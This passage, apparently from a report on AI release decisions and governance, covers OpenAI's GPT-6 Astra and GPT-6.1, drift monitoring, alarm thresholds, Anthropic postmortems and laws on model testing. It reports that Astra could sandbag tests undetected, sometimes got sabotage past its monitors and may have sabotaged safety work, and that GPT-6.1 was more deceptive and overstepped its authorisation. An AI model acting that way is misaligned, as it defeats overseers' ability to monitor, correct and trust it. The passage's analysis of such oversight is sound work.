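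Because of the July breach, OpenAI separately paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs for longer. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety. Astra hadn't taken part in the breach, but its training depended on the same kind of infrastructure. On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large run for future versions of Astra after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

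On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and said that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI considered whether attackers could misuse Astra to cause severe harm, and whether Astra could cause such harm through actions nobody had asked for. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one attempt in twelve for the other safeguards to stop, including classifiers, stricter refusals for accounts that seem risky, and limits on who can use the most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers got those abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders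 through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI relied mainly on better alignment to prevent unrequested actions. It built one test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the July breach, and Astra never attacked the planted targets. OpenAI also uses classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. It accepted some false stops and warned users that the classifiers might interrupt legitimate work.

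The second layer has a weakness because, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges, Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past them.

Transformer, a publication that covers AI, called the combination a recipe for a model that is very hard to monitor or control. It quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging safety work it didn't like. OpenAI responds that the evasion happened mostly when testers asked for it, that alignment is the main protection, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

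This answer is reasonable, but it makes the release depend heavily on the alignment tests. Developers need a second safeguard most when the first one fails, and a misaligned model is the most likely to use its ability to hide from a monitor. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Outsiders also can't easily check the decision against the rule, because OpenAI was changing the rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. It had good reason to, since the old text left the safeguards for that level undefined. The new monitoring also added about 20% to computing costs, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't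 changing the rule just for its own convenience. But outsiders can't tell whether the new standard was set before or after Astra's tests.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the cost of persistence

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was more deceptive and worse at staying within its authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

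Persistence helps an agent try another way when the first one fails, but it can also lead the agent past a restriction. If the account agent can't resolve a double payment because one payment came from the husband's account, a less persistent version gives up and asks for help, while a more persistent one may open his record. The second version would score higher on a benchmark that counts completed tasks, so a company that chose versions by that score could unintentionally make violations more common.

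Beaumont describes the decision as a delay, while other reports say that OpenAI shelved or scrapped the release. The difference matters less than it seems, because OpenAI could repair the model and release the result under another name, as the account agent's engineers would with a failed version. It matters more whether the repaired model passes the same versions of the tests that stopped GPT-6.1.

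OpenAI may have been seeking good publicity. It announced the decision on the day it published its guidelines on safety cases, and one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, so it stood to gain from looking careful. But an October launch of a finished model is a lot to give up for publicity, and OpenAI cited specific faults as the reason. The safety explanation seems more likely, though the company could have had both motives.

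### Telling a rule from a judgement

The GPT-6.1 decision is the best evidence in these cases that a bad test result can stop a release. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI has a fixed rule. If the company had published a limit on deception before the test and the model's score afterward, anyone could see that the model had exceeded the limit. Instead, outsiders don't know what the limit was or whether OpenAI would apply the same one to the next model.

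OpenAI could have applied a simple rule that no model may be worse than its predecessor on these tests. The rule would be easy to publish and would explain the decision, but it would be a poor safety standard on its own. It would allow a bad model to follow a bad predecessor, and small declines could add up. If each new model were allowed to be half a percentage point worse, because a gap that small might be chance, the fifth could be 2.5 points worse than the original. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit, like the account agent's 1%.

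Known cases also can't show how often bad results stop a model, because companies have good reason to announce a cautious decision and little reason to announce that they overruled a warning. If a developer got worrying results for ten models and released nine of them, the public might hear only about the one it withheld. Outsiders learned about the testers' doubts over GPT-4o because the release failed in public and OpenAI chose to explain why.

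*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve developers' policies, suggests that the problem goes beyond OpenAI. It concludes that the frameworks may work better for improving risk management inside a company than for holding the company to account. Discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify, and companies often leave important details until later. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, who in other high-risk industries help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

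Three days before the GPT-6.1 announcement, Cotra (2026) made a more basic criticism in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model with good alignment scores may only have learned to do well on the tests. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

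Cotra accepts that this has limits. METR's report on the July breach described its methods but left out its prompts and code, and companies will always want to protect some trade secrets. More published evidence also wouldn't by itself produce a threshold, because two scientists can agree on a model's deception rate and still disagree about whether to release it.

The two demands suit different risks. Cotra's case for publishing evidence first is convincing for loss of control, where nobody yet knows what to measure. For unauthorised transactions, OpenAI already has a test and has published Astra's results. It could state a limit before it tests the next model, and publish the results even if it cancels the release. Publishing GPT-6.1's results would have shown whether its rate of unauthorised transactions with the approval policy exceeded Astra's 4.3%, and by how much.

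## Testing after release and deciding whether to continue

Once the account agent is handling real accounts, the company can measure its violation rate directly instead of forecasting it. Suppose the engineers check a sample of 5,000 sessions a week, where a session is one customer's exchange with the agent, and usually find about ten violations, a rate of 0.2%. If they find 22 one week, the agent may have become worse, but the increase could also come from harder customer requests, a change in the grader, or chance.

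### Four causes of an apparent change

If chance isn't the explanation, there are four likely causes. The provider may have updated the model. Someone may have changed the programs or machines that run the model and connect it to customers. Customers may be using the agent differently, or the grader may have changed. The company needs to know which, because rolling back the agent won't change what customers ask for, and correcting the grader won't help a customer whose records the agent has read.

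The engineers can tell most of these causes apart with three checks. They rerun the regression suite, the fixed set of requests they kept from earlier versions. They sort the sampled sessions by request type and compare the violation rate within each type. They also run the current grader on stored outputs whose grades they already know.

| Cause | Regression suite | Samples of real use | Old outputs, graded again |
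|---|---|---|---|
| Model updated | Results change | Rate changes within some types of request | Same grades |
| Serving software changed | Results change, perhaps only at some times or on some machines | Rate changes, perhaps for only some customers | Same grades |
| Customers changed | Same results | Mix of requests changes, but the rate within each type doesn't | Same grades |
| Grader changed | Results seem to change | Rate seems to change | Different grades |

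It makes sense to regrade the old outputs first, because this costs little and a faulty grader would spoil the other two checks.

An agent's violation rate can rise because customers' requests have changed, even if the agent has not become worse at handling them. Suppose 5% of requests could lead the agent to exceed its permission, and it does so in 4% of those, which gives the usual violation rate of 0.2%. If the company launches a joint billing offer for couples and the share of such requests rises to 10%, the violation rate doubles to 0.4%, although the agent still breaks the rule in only 4% of them. The company has to act on the extra violations, but retraining the agent on its old cases would not address their cause.

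For the regression suite, *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift between two versions as the share of requests for which they produce different kinds of outcome, such as answering, refusing, or authorising an action. The differences show engineers which requests to read, but a difference isn't necessarily a fault, since the new version may be right. The measure misses cases in which both versions answer and only the new answer is wrong.

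Engineers also need to know how often two runs of the same version differ. If the old and new versions of the account agent differ on 30 of 400 core requests, but two runs of the old version differ on 12, the update probably accounts for only about 18 of the differences.

The 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou included a check for self-disagreement, which found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The study is now mainly of historical interest. *A Calibrated Instrument* objects that neither this study nor several later ones stated how small a change they could detect, and tairc says the results don't establish a general rate of decline. Chen and colleagues also compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different, so they weren't testing for silent changes.

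A 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, which *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes, comes closer. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name, which OpenAI could reassign to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Detecting a provider's silent changes

The three checks can't reliably distinguish a new model from new serving software, and a company that rents its model can't inspect either. But it can cheaply detect that something has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 model endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. Each time, they asked for one token and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These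 values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent sets of 24 readings and flagged only very large shifts.

The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Checking hourly costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 questions from MMLU.

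Nobody confirmed the suspected changes. The researchers report contacting four providers, of which two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method also works only where a provider discloses token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. Most importantly for the account agent, the method can't distinguish a model update from a change in how the model is served, or show whether violations have become more common. The company could use it to decide when to rerun the regression suite.

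If the same model is available through two cloud services, the engineers can run the suite on both. A fault that appears on only one probably comes from the serving software.

### Faster warnings or fewer false alarms

The engineers need to decide in advance how many violations in a week should set off an alarm. If violations occur independently at a steady rate, the weekly number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With an average of λ, the chance of exactly *k* violations is

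P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / *k*!.

At the usual rate, λ is 10, and the chance of 20 or more violations in a week is about 0.35%, so an alarm set at 20 goes off falsely about once in 290 weeks. If the rate doubles, λ becomes 20, and the alarm has about a 53% chance of detecting the change in any one week. Its chance of detecting the change at least once in two weeks is about 78% (1 − 0.47²).

| Alarm at | False alarm about once in | Doubling caught in one week | Doubling caught within two weeks |
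|---|---|---|---|
| 16 violations | 21 weeks | 84% | 98% |
| 18 | 70 weeks | 70% | 91% |
| 20 | 290 weeks | 53% | 78% |
| 22 | 1,430 weeks | 36% | 59% |

The best row depends on what each mistake costs. With 10,000 sessions a day, a doubling from 0.2% to 0.4% adds about 140 violations a week, or £5,600 at £40 each. An alarm at 16 catches the doubling about 0.7 weeks sooner on average than an alarm at 20, saving roughly £3,900. But if each false alarm takes £2,000 of the engineers' time, an alarm at 16 costs about £4,700 more a year. On these figures, the lower alarm pays for itself only if the rate doubles more than about once in ten months. The £40 covers fixing a violation but not the harm to a customer's privacy, so a cautious company might still choose 16.

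A weekly alarm often misses smaller rises. If the violation rate rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, a weekly alarm set at 20 violations has only about a 41% chance of going off within four weeks. An alarm set at 56 violations over a four-week period has about a 71% chance, and goes off falsely about once in 410 weeks. The company could use both, because the four-week alarm alone would respond too slowly to a sudden fault.

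*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as a search for the moment when a system's usual behaviour changes persistently. That requires a good estimate of the usual behaviour, which isn't available for a new agent. If the true rate were 0.24% rather than 0.2%, the alarm at 20 would go off falsely about once in 47 weeks. The engineers should therefore recalculate the settings after the first few months, using only weeks in which they found no fault. Otherwise a gradual decline would be counted as usual behaviour.

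Sampling may be unnecessary for violations that a program can recognise. If the program checks all 70,000 sessions in a week, a doubling of the violation rate raises the number of violations from about 140 to about 280, far more than chance would produce. Sampling then matters mainly for sessions that people have to judge, such as those where a customer's permission was ambiguous.

### Faults that the tests missed

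In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made Claude's answers worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, explains what happened:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
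- On 25 August, a misconfiguration began corrupting some outputs. For example, Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.
- New code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled the code back for that model on 4 September.

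Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

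An average would also have hidden how unevenly the routing error affected people. After one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

The account agent's tests would probably miss a fault like this in its early stage. Suppose it affects 0.8% of sessions and the agent breaks the permission rule in 10% of those. The weekly average rises from 10 violations to about 14, and an alarm at 20 has about a 7% chance of going off in a given week. The 628-request release test would send about five requests to the faulty servers and probably find nothing. The company would be more likely to catch the fault if it logged which server handled each session and compared violation rates between servers.

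Anthropic responded by building more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on its production systems. Testing in production is a sensible remedy for the routing error, which a test on a correctly configured server could not have found. But a similar episode in 2026 showed that it doesn't cover every fault in a product.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April 2026, traces another round of complaints to three changes in the company's coding and agent products. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's interface weren't affected.

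On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to make it faster. Its tests had correctly shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks, but the company misjudged what users wanted. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Anthropic did not catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or use by its own staff. It occurred only in these idle sessions, and unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

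In the third change, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. It had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no decline on the evaluations it ran. When it later ran a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. It now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It has also promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable.

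To apply the lessons from both episodes, the account agent's engineers could add test sessions in which the customer returns after two hours, and run the regression suite even when they change only the tone of the agent's replies.

OpenAI's Codex team spent a week investigating complaints that its coding tool had got worse since September 2025, and found no single cause. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports slightly worse results on some older hardware, which the team removed, and a bug that made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also running more sessions long enough for the tool to summarise and clear the conversation, which lowers performance, and their setups had become more complex. The team found these causes partly by linking each complaint to the exact hardware involved.

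### Who acts on an alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone knows what to do when it goes off. The company could set these rules before release.

| Signal | Action | Who may act without waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 19 violations in a week | Investigate: regrade old outputs, rerun the regression suite and read the violations | The engineer on duty |
| 20 or more | Narrow permissions: the agent only drafts refunds and a separate program limits the records it can open | The engineer on duty |
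| 20 or more, soon after a recorded change | Roll back the change as well | The engineer on duty |
| 39 or more, or one very serious violation | Withdraw the agent from service | A program, automatically |

The number 39 comes from the release rule. With 39 violations in 5,000 sessions, the upper confidence bound on the violation rate passes 1%, so testing can no longer show that the agent meets the company's 1% limit. A rate of 0.4%, or 20 violations, is well within the rule, but it sets off an alarm because an unexplained doubling could be the start of something worse.

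Anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent, but only the chief risk officer should be able to restore its full permissions. If an engineer stops the agent by mistake, customers have to wait for a human to help them, but if stopping it requires a meeting, the agent may irreversibly expose more strangers' records by reading them in the meantime.

It can also be right to roll back before anyone has proved the cause. In September 2025 Anthropic reversed the token-selection code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the fault in that model. But a rollback needs an old version that still works, and the provider may have withdrawn the previous model. Switching to a different model is slow. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by the news site VentureBeat of people working on AI at companies with at least 100 employees.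 Among those whose company had replaced the model in a live system, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of additional engineering, and 36% said more than a month. The account agent's company should therefore keep the drafting mode ready, along with enough staff to handle requests without the agent.

A design called GovLLM automates the decision to withdraw a model. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, objects to treating a system as compliant indefinitely because it once passed an audit. In GovLLM, a model starts in a test stage and can enter production only after it meets the required thresholds and a person approves it. Once the model is in use, other language models grade its answers against criteria such as privacy and transparency. If its score falls below a set level, GovLLM suspends it until it has been tested again.

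The order of these steps is sound because a person has to approve the model's admission, but nobody has to approve its removal. The evidence for the graders is much weaker. Dussert tested four small models as graders on 49 cases, and they agreed with the expected yes-or-no answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time. Changing the order of the questions lowered one grader's agreement on privacy by 25 percentage points. Assigning each criterion to its best grader raised overall agreement to 72.6%, but Dussert chose the graders using the same cases, so the figure is probably too high.

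Dussert also hasn't tested drift detection on production data. Graders this unreliable could suspend good models and leave bad ones running, and they couldn't detect a change from 0.2% to 0.4%. The account agent's company could use GovLLM's automatic suspension but base it on comparing access logs with permissions.

### Approving changes and their tests in advance

Running the full release test after every small correction would be expensive, and engineers might put off useful repairs to avoid it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices that use AI, because a manufacturer must generally submit a change for review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve specified future changes, and the way the manufacturer will test them, when it authorises the device. According to the FDA's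 *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

1. A description of each planned change, such as retraining the model on new data of the same kind.
2. A protocol for making, testing and releasing the change, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests will control those risks.

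The manufacturer compares the changed device with both the original and the most recent version, so small declines can't add up unnoticed. If a change fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't make the change. It may test again if it finds that something unrelated to the plan, such as faulty testing equipment, caused the failure.

The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes, which must keep the device within its intended use. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission. The FDA (2025) reissued the guidance in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications to a device still require a new submission. The guidance consists of recommendations, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can face legal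 action.

The chief risk officer could approve a similar plan for the account agent, which would decide how much testing each change needs.

| Change | Test before full use |
|---|---|
| New model or snapshot, new tool, wider permissions, weaker safeguard, or new instructions about permission | Full release test on 628 fresh requests |
| Other changes to the prompt or to the company's own software | Regression suite against both the original and the last version, then a gradual rollout |
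| Correction to the grader | Regrade stored outputs, and repeat the release decision if the corrected result would have failed |
| Unexplained rise in violations | Keep permissions narrow; run the full test if the cause remains unknown |

The comparison with medical devices doesn't hold when the provider changes the model, because a device manufacturer can specify its own updates in advance, but the account agent's company can't plan for an update it doesn't know about. Using a fixed snapshot of the model makes unannounced changes less common. If the company learns that its provider has replaced the model anyway, it should narrow the agent's permissions that day and restore them only after the full release test.

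## Outside checks and what the law requires

Unlike a device manufacturer's change plan, the account agent's plan binds the company only as long as its own managers follow it. The law applies to developers of general-purpose AI models, but neither the EU nor the US requires them to get a licence before release. The rules on testing are less demanding than a licence requirement, and they vary considerably in what they require.

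### Four kinds of duty

A law could place four duties on the account agent's company.

1. Run a test: look for unauthorised actions before release.
2. Report the result, to the public or to a regulator.
3. Follow its own framework: keep to whatever release rule it has published.
4. Withhold a system that fails.

Suppose the agent breaks the permission rule in 1.4% of runs. The company could test the agent, publish the figure and release it anyway without breaching either of the first two duties. The duty to follow its own framework would stop the release, but only because the company chose to set a 1% limit. A promise to "weigh all the evidence" would be hard to breach. A duty to withhold is the strongest, provided someone other than the company decides what counts as failing.

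| | Run a test | Report the result | Follow own framework | Withhold a failing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | To the regulator | Not directly | No fixed limit, but the regulator can order a withdrawal |
| Safety chapter of the EU code | Yes, in detail | To the regulator, with public summaries where needed | Yes | Yes, by the developer's own criteria |
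| California's SB 53 | No specified test | Public summary at release | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No specified test | Public summary at release | Yes | No |
| White House accord | No specified test | No | Internal standards, voluntarily | No |

All five concern the companies that build the largest models, so none would require the account agent's company to run its 628 requests. That company's legal exposure comes from other laws. Under EU data protection law, for example, an agent that reads a stranger's record has probably caused a personal data breach, which the company may have to report within 72 hours.

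### The EU's act and code

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

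The Act sets no failing score, so an order to withdraw a model would rest on the Commission's judgement that the risk was serious.

The code of practice for general-purpose models fills in the detail. It is voluntary, but a developer that signs it has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter has four requirements that bear on the quality of a test:

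- Rigour. A result has to be sound within the test and has to hold outside it. Developers must try to draw out a model's full ability and guard against a model that underperforms on purpose.
- Reproducibility. Other people should get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.
- Repetition. Developers run lighter evaluations at set points during a model's life and a full assessment before release. They also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.
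- Independence. Qualified outsiders must test the model too, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable.

This covers most of what makes the account agent's test trustworthy, but the code sets no pass mark and no minimum sample size for a claim about a rate. Engineers working under it would have to justify 628 runs, and they could probably justify 300 to a lenient reader.

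The code allows signatories to go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Each signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable" but must send them to the AI Office, which can object.

### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publicly summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

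For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. Fines for multiple violations can add up, and a public lawsuit over safety would cost the company more than the fine. Still, the penalty alone is unlikely to outweigh the benefits of a launch.

New York's RAISE Act cannot be enforced until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025 dropped that ban and followed California in requiring transparency instead.

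At federal level there is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed it, and in early December they agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

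| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum in-house standards for those controls into effect, and try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

An outsider can easily check some of these promises, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The order is also odd, because companies may hire an auditor a month before they have any minimum standards to audit against, and each company writes its own standards. A company could meet every deadline and still release a model that its auditor thinks is unsafe.

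### How OpenAI's practice became a public commitment

SB 53 doesn't require any test, but it makes companies legally accountable for their own written commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both its framework under the California law and the public summary of the fuller document that the EU code requires. California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court for breaking a promise in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, whereas OpenAI mainly risks embarrassment if it breaks its older Preparedness Framework.

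Some of the promises are substantial. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it enough. It will record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. It will reassess the framework every year and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The document also names OpenAI OpCo as the legal entity responsible in the US and OpenAI Ireland, which has its own board, as the one responsible in the EU.

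The record of conditions is worth copying. The account agent's company might write that its test result holds only while customers can't widen their permissions through the chat. If someone later proposes letting them do so, the engineers will know they need a new test.

The legal document also covers smaller disasters than the voluntary Preparedness Framework. It covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the Framework's definition of severe harm. It also includes harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

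The promises are weakest on how OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, which it describes as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI says it "may" ask outside experts for input, although the EU code normally requires outside evaluation. The document applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases where a model might get around oversight. That exception matters a lot, because the breach of July 2026 came mostly from a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

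The tiers for loss of control show how hard such wording would be to enforce. A model reaches the second of three tiers if, among other things, it can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's monitors when OpenAI told it to evade them. A prosecutor would have to show that evading the monitors sometimes counts as doing so reliably. OpenAI also labels this tier exploratory.

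Requiring companies to follow their own rules also gives them a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, accuses Anthropic of being the first to write a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with nothing binding about internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Both can be right, because a company that could be sued over every promise will sensibly keep its most ambitious ones out of the legal document. The public then gets an enforceable minimum, along with stronger promises that nobody can enforce.

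### When a provision requires evaluation at all

Most governments outside the US and China have written something about testing AI, but it is easy to overestimate how much of it binds developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Instead of counting whole laws, it looks at what each provision requires, from whom, and with what legal force.

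A provision counts as requiring model evaluation only if it is binding, applies to the developer and demands the evaluation itself. A national strategy that announces a testing institute doesn't qualify, because no developer has to use the institute. A ban on AI-assisted fraud applies to the fraudster, and only after the harm. A rule that banks must check their software applies to the bank, which can't see how the model was trained.

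Schwab and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 jurisdictions in their sample address at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Yet only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample places a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, and almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on what it finds. The paper is a working draft with data up to 30 July 2026, so individual entries may change, but a few corrections would not close the gap between what governments discuss and what they require.

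If the EU is the exception, it matters whether its rules change the models people use elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. Christoph argues that a developer can sell one model everywhere and attach better paperwork in Europe, so the rest of the world gains little. Iradukunda argued a year earlier that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that building a separate model for each market costs too much. The answer probably depends on the safeguard. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes it for everyone, but a developer can switch classifiers and access limits on for one country and off for another.

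Incident reporting, which is meant to catch what testing misses, also has gaps. Gomez and colleagues, cited in the same survey, compared SB 53 with the EU Act and found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. For example, a thousand AI-assisted frauds of $2 million each would cause $2 billion in damage, twice California's $1 billion threshold, but each would fall far below it.

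### What outside evaluators may see, test, publish and stop

With so little law, most outside checking happens by agreement with the developer. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have desks and company equipment at Anthropic. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate for the company.

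A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. One of the projects is Transluce's six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| See | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Whatever the agreed scope covers |
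| Test | Risks from Anthropic's models | An agreed topic |
| Publish | Its own reports; Anthropic can't veto them but can require some redactions | Their own reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Stop | Nothing | Nothing |

The last row shows how these arrangements differ from a gate. An assessor who finds a serious fault can tell the company and, eventually, the public, but the release goes ahead unless the company decides otherwise.

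Publication without a veto still matters a lot, since Anthropic could have blocked METR's earlier reviews altogether. Boero (2026) rightly makes it the headline in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But redaction can still remove important evidence. In November METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, on terms that let the company redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers.

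That may well be true, but readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR doesn't sell the model. METR could also disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see how much is missing.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't fill that role because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline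 the audit.

The objection about authority is the strongest of these, because Anthropic can dismiss its outside evaluators, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic would, however, have to do so publicly and explain why. The objection that evaluators are too close to Anthropic is harder to assess. Anthropic's own criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold its equity or depend on it for money, but friendship is a subtler influence than either. The best evidence so far is what METR has written, which has been critical.

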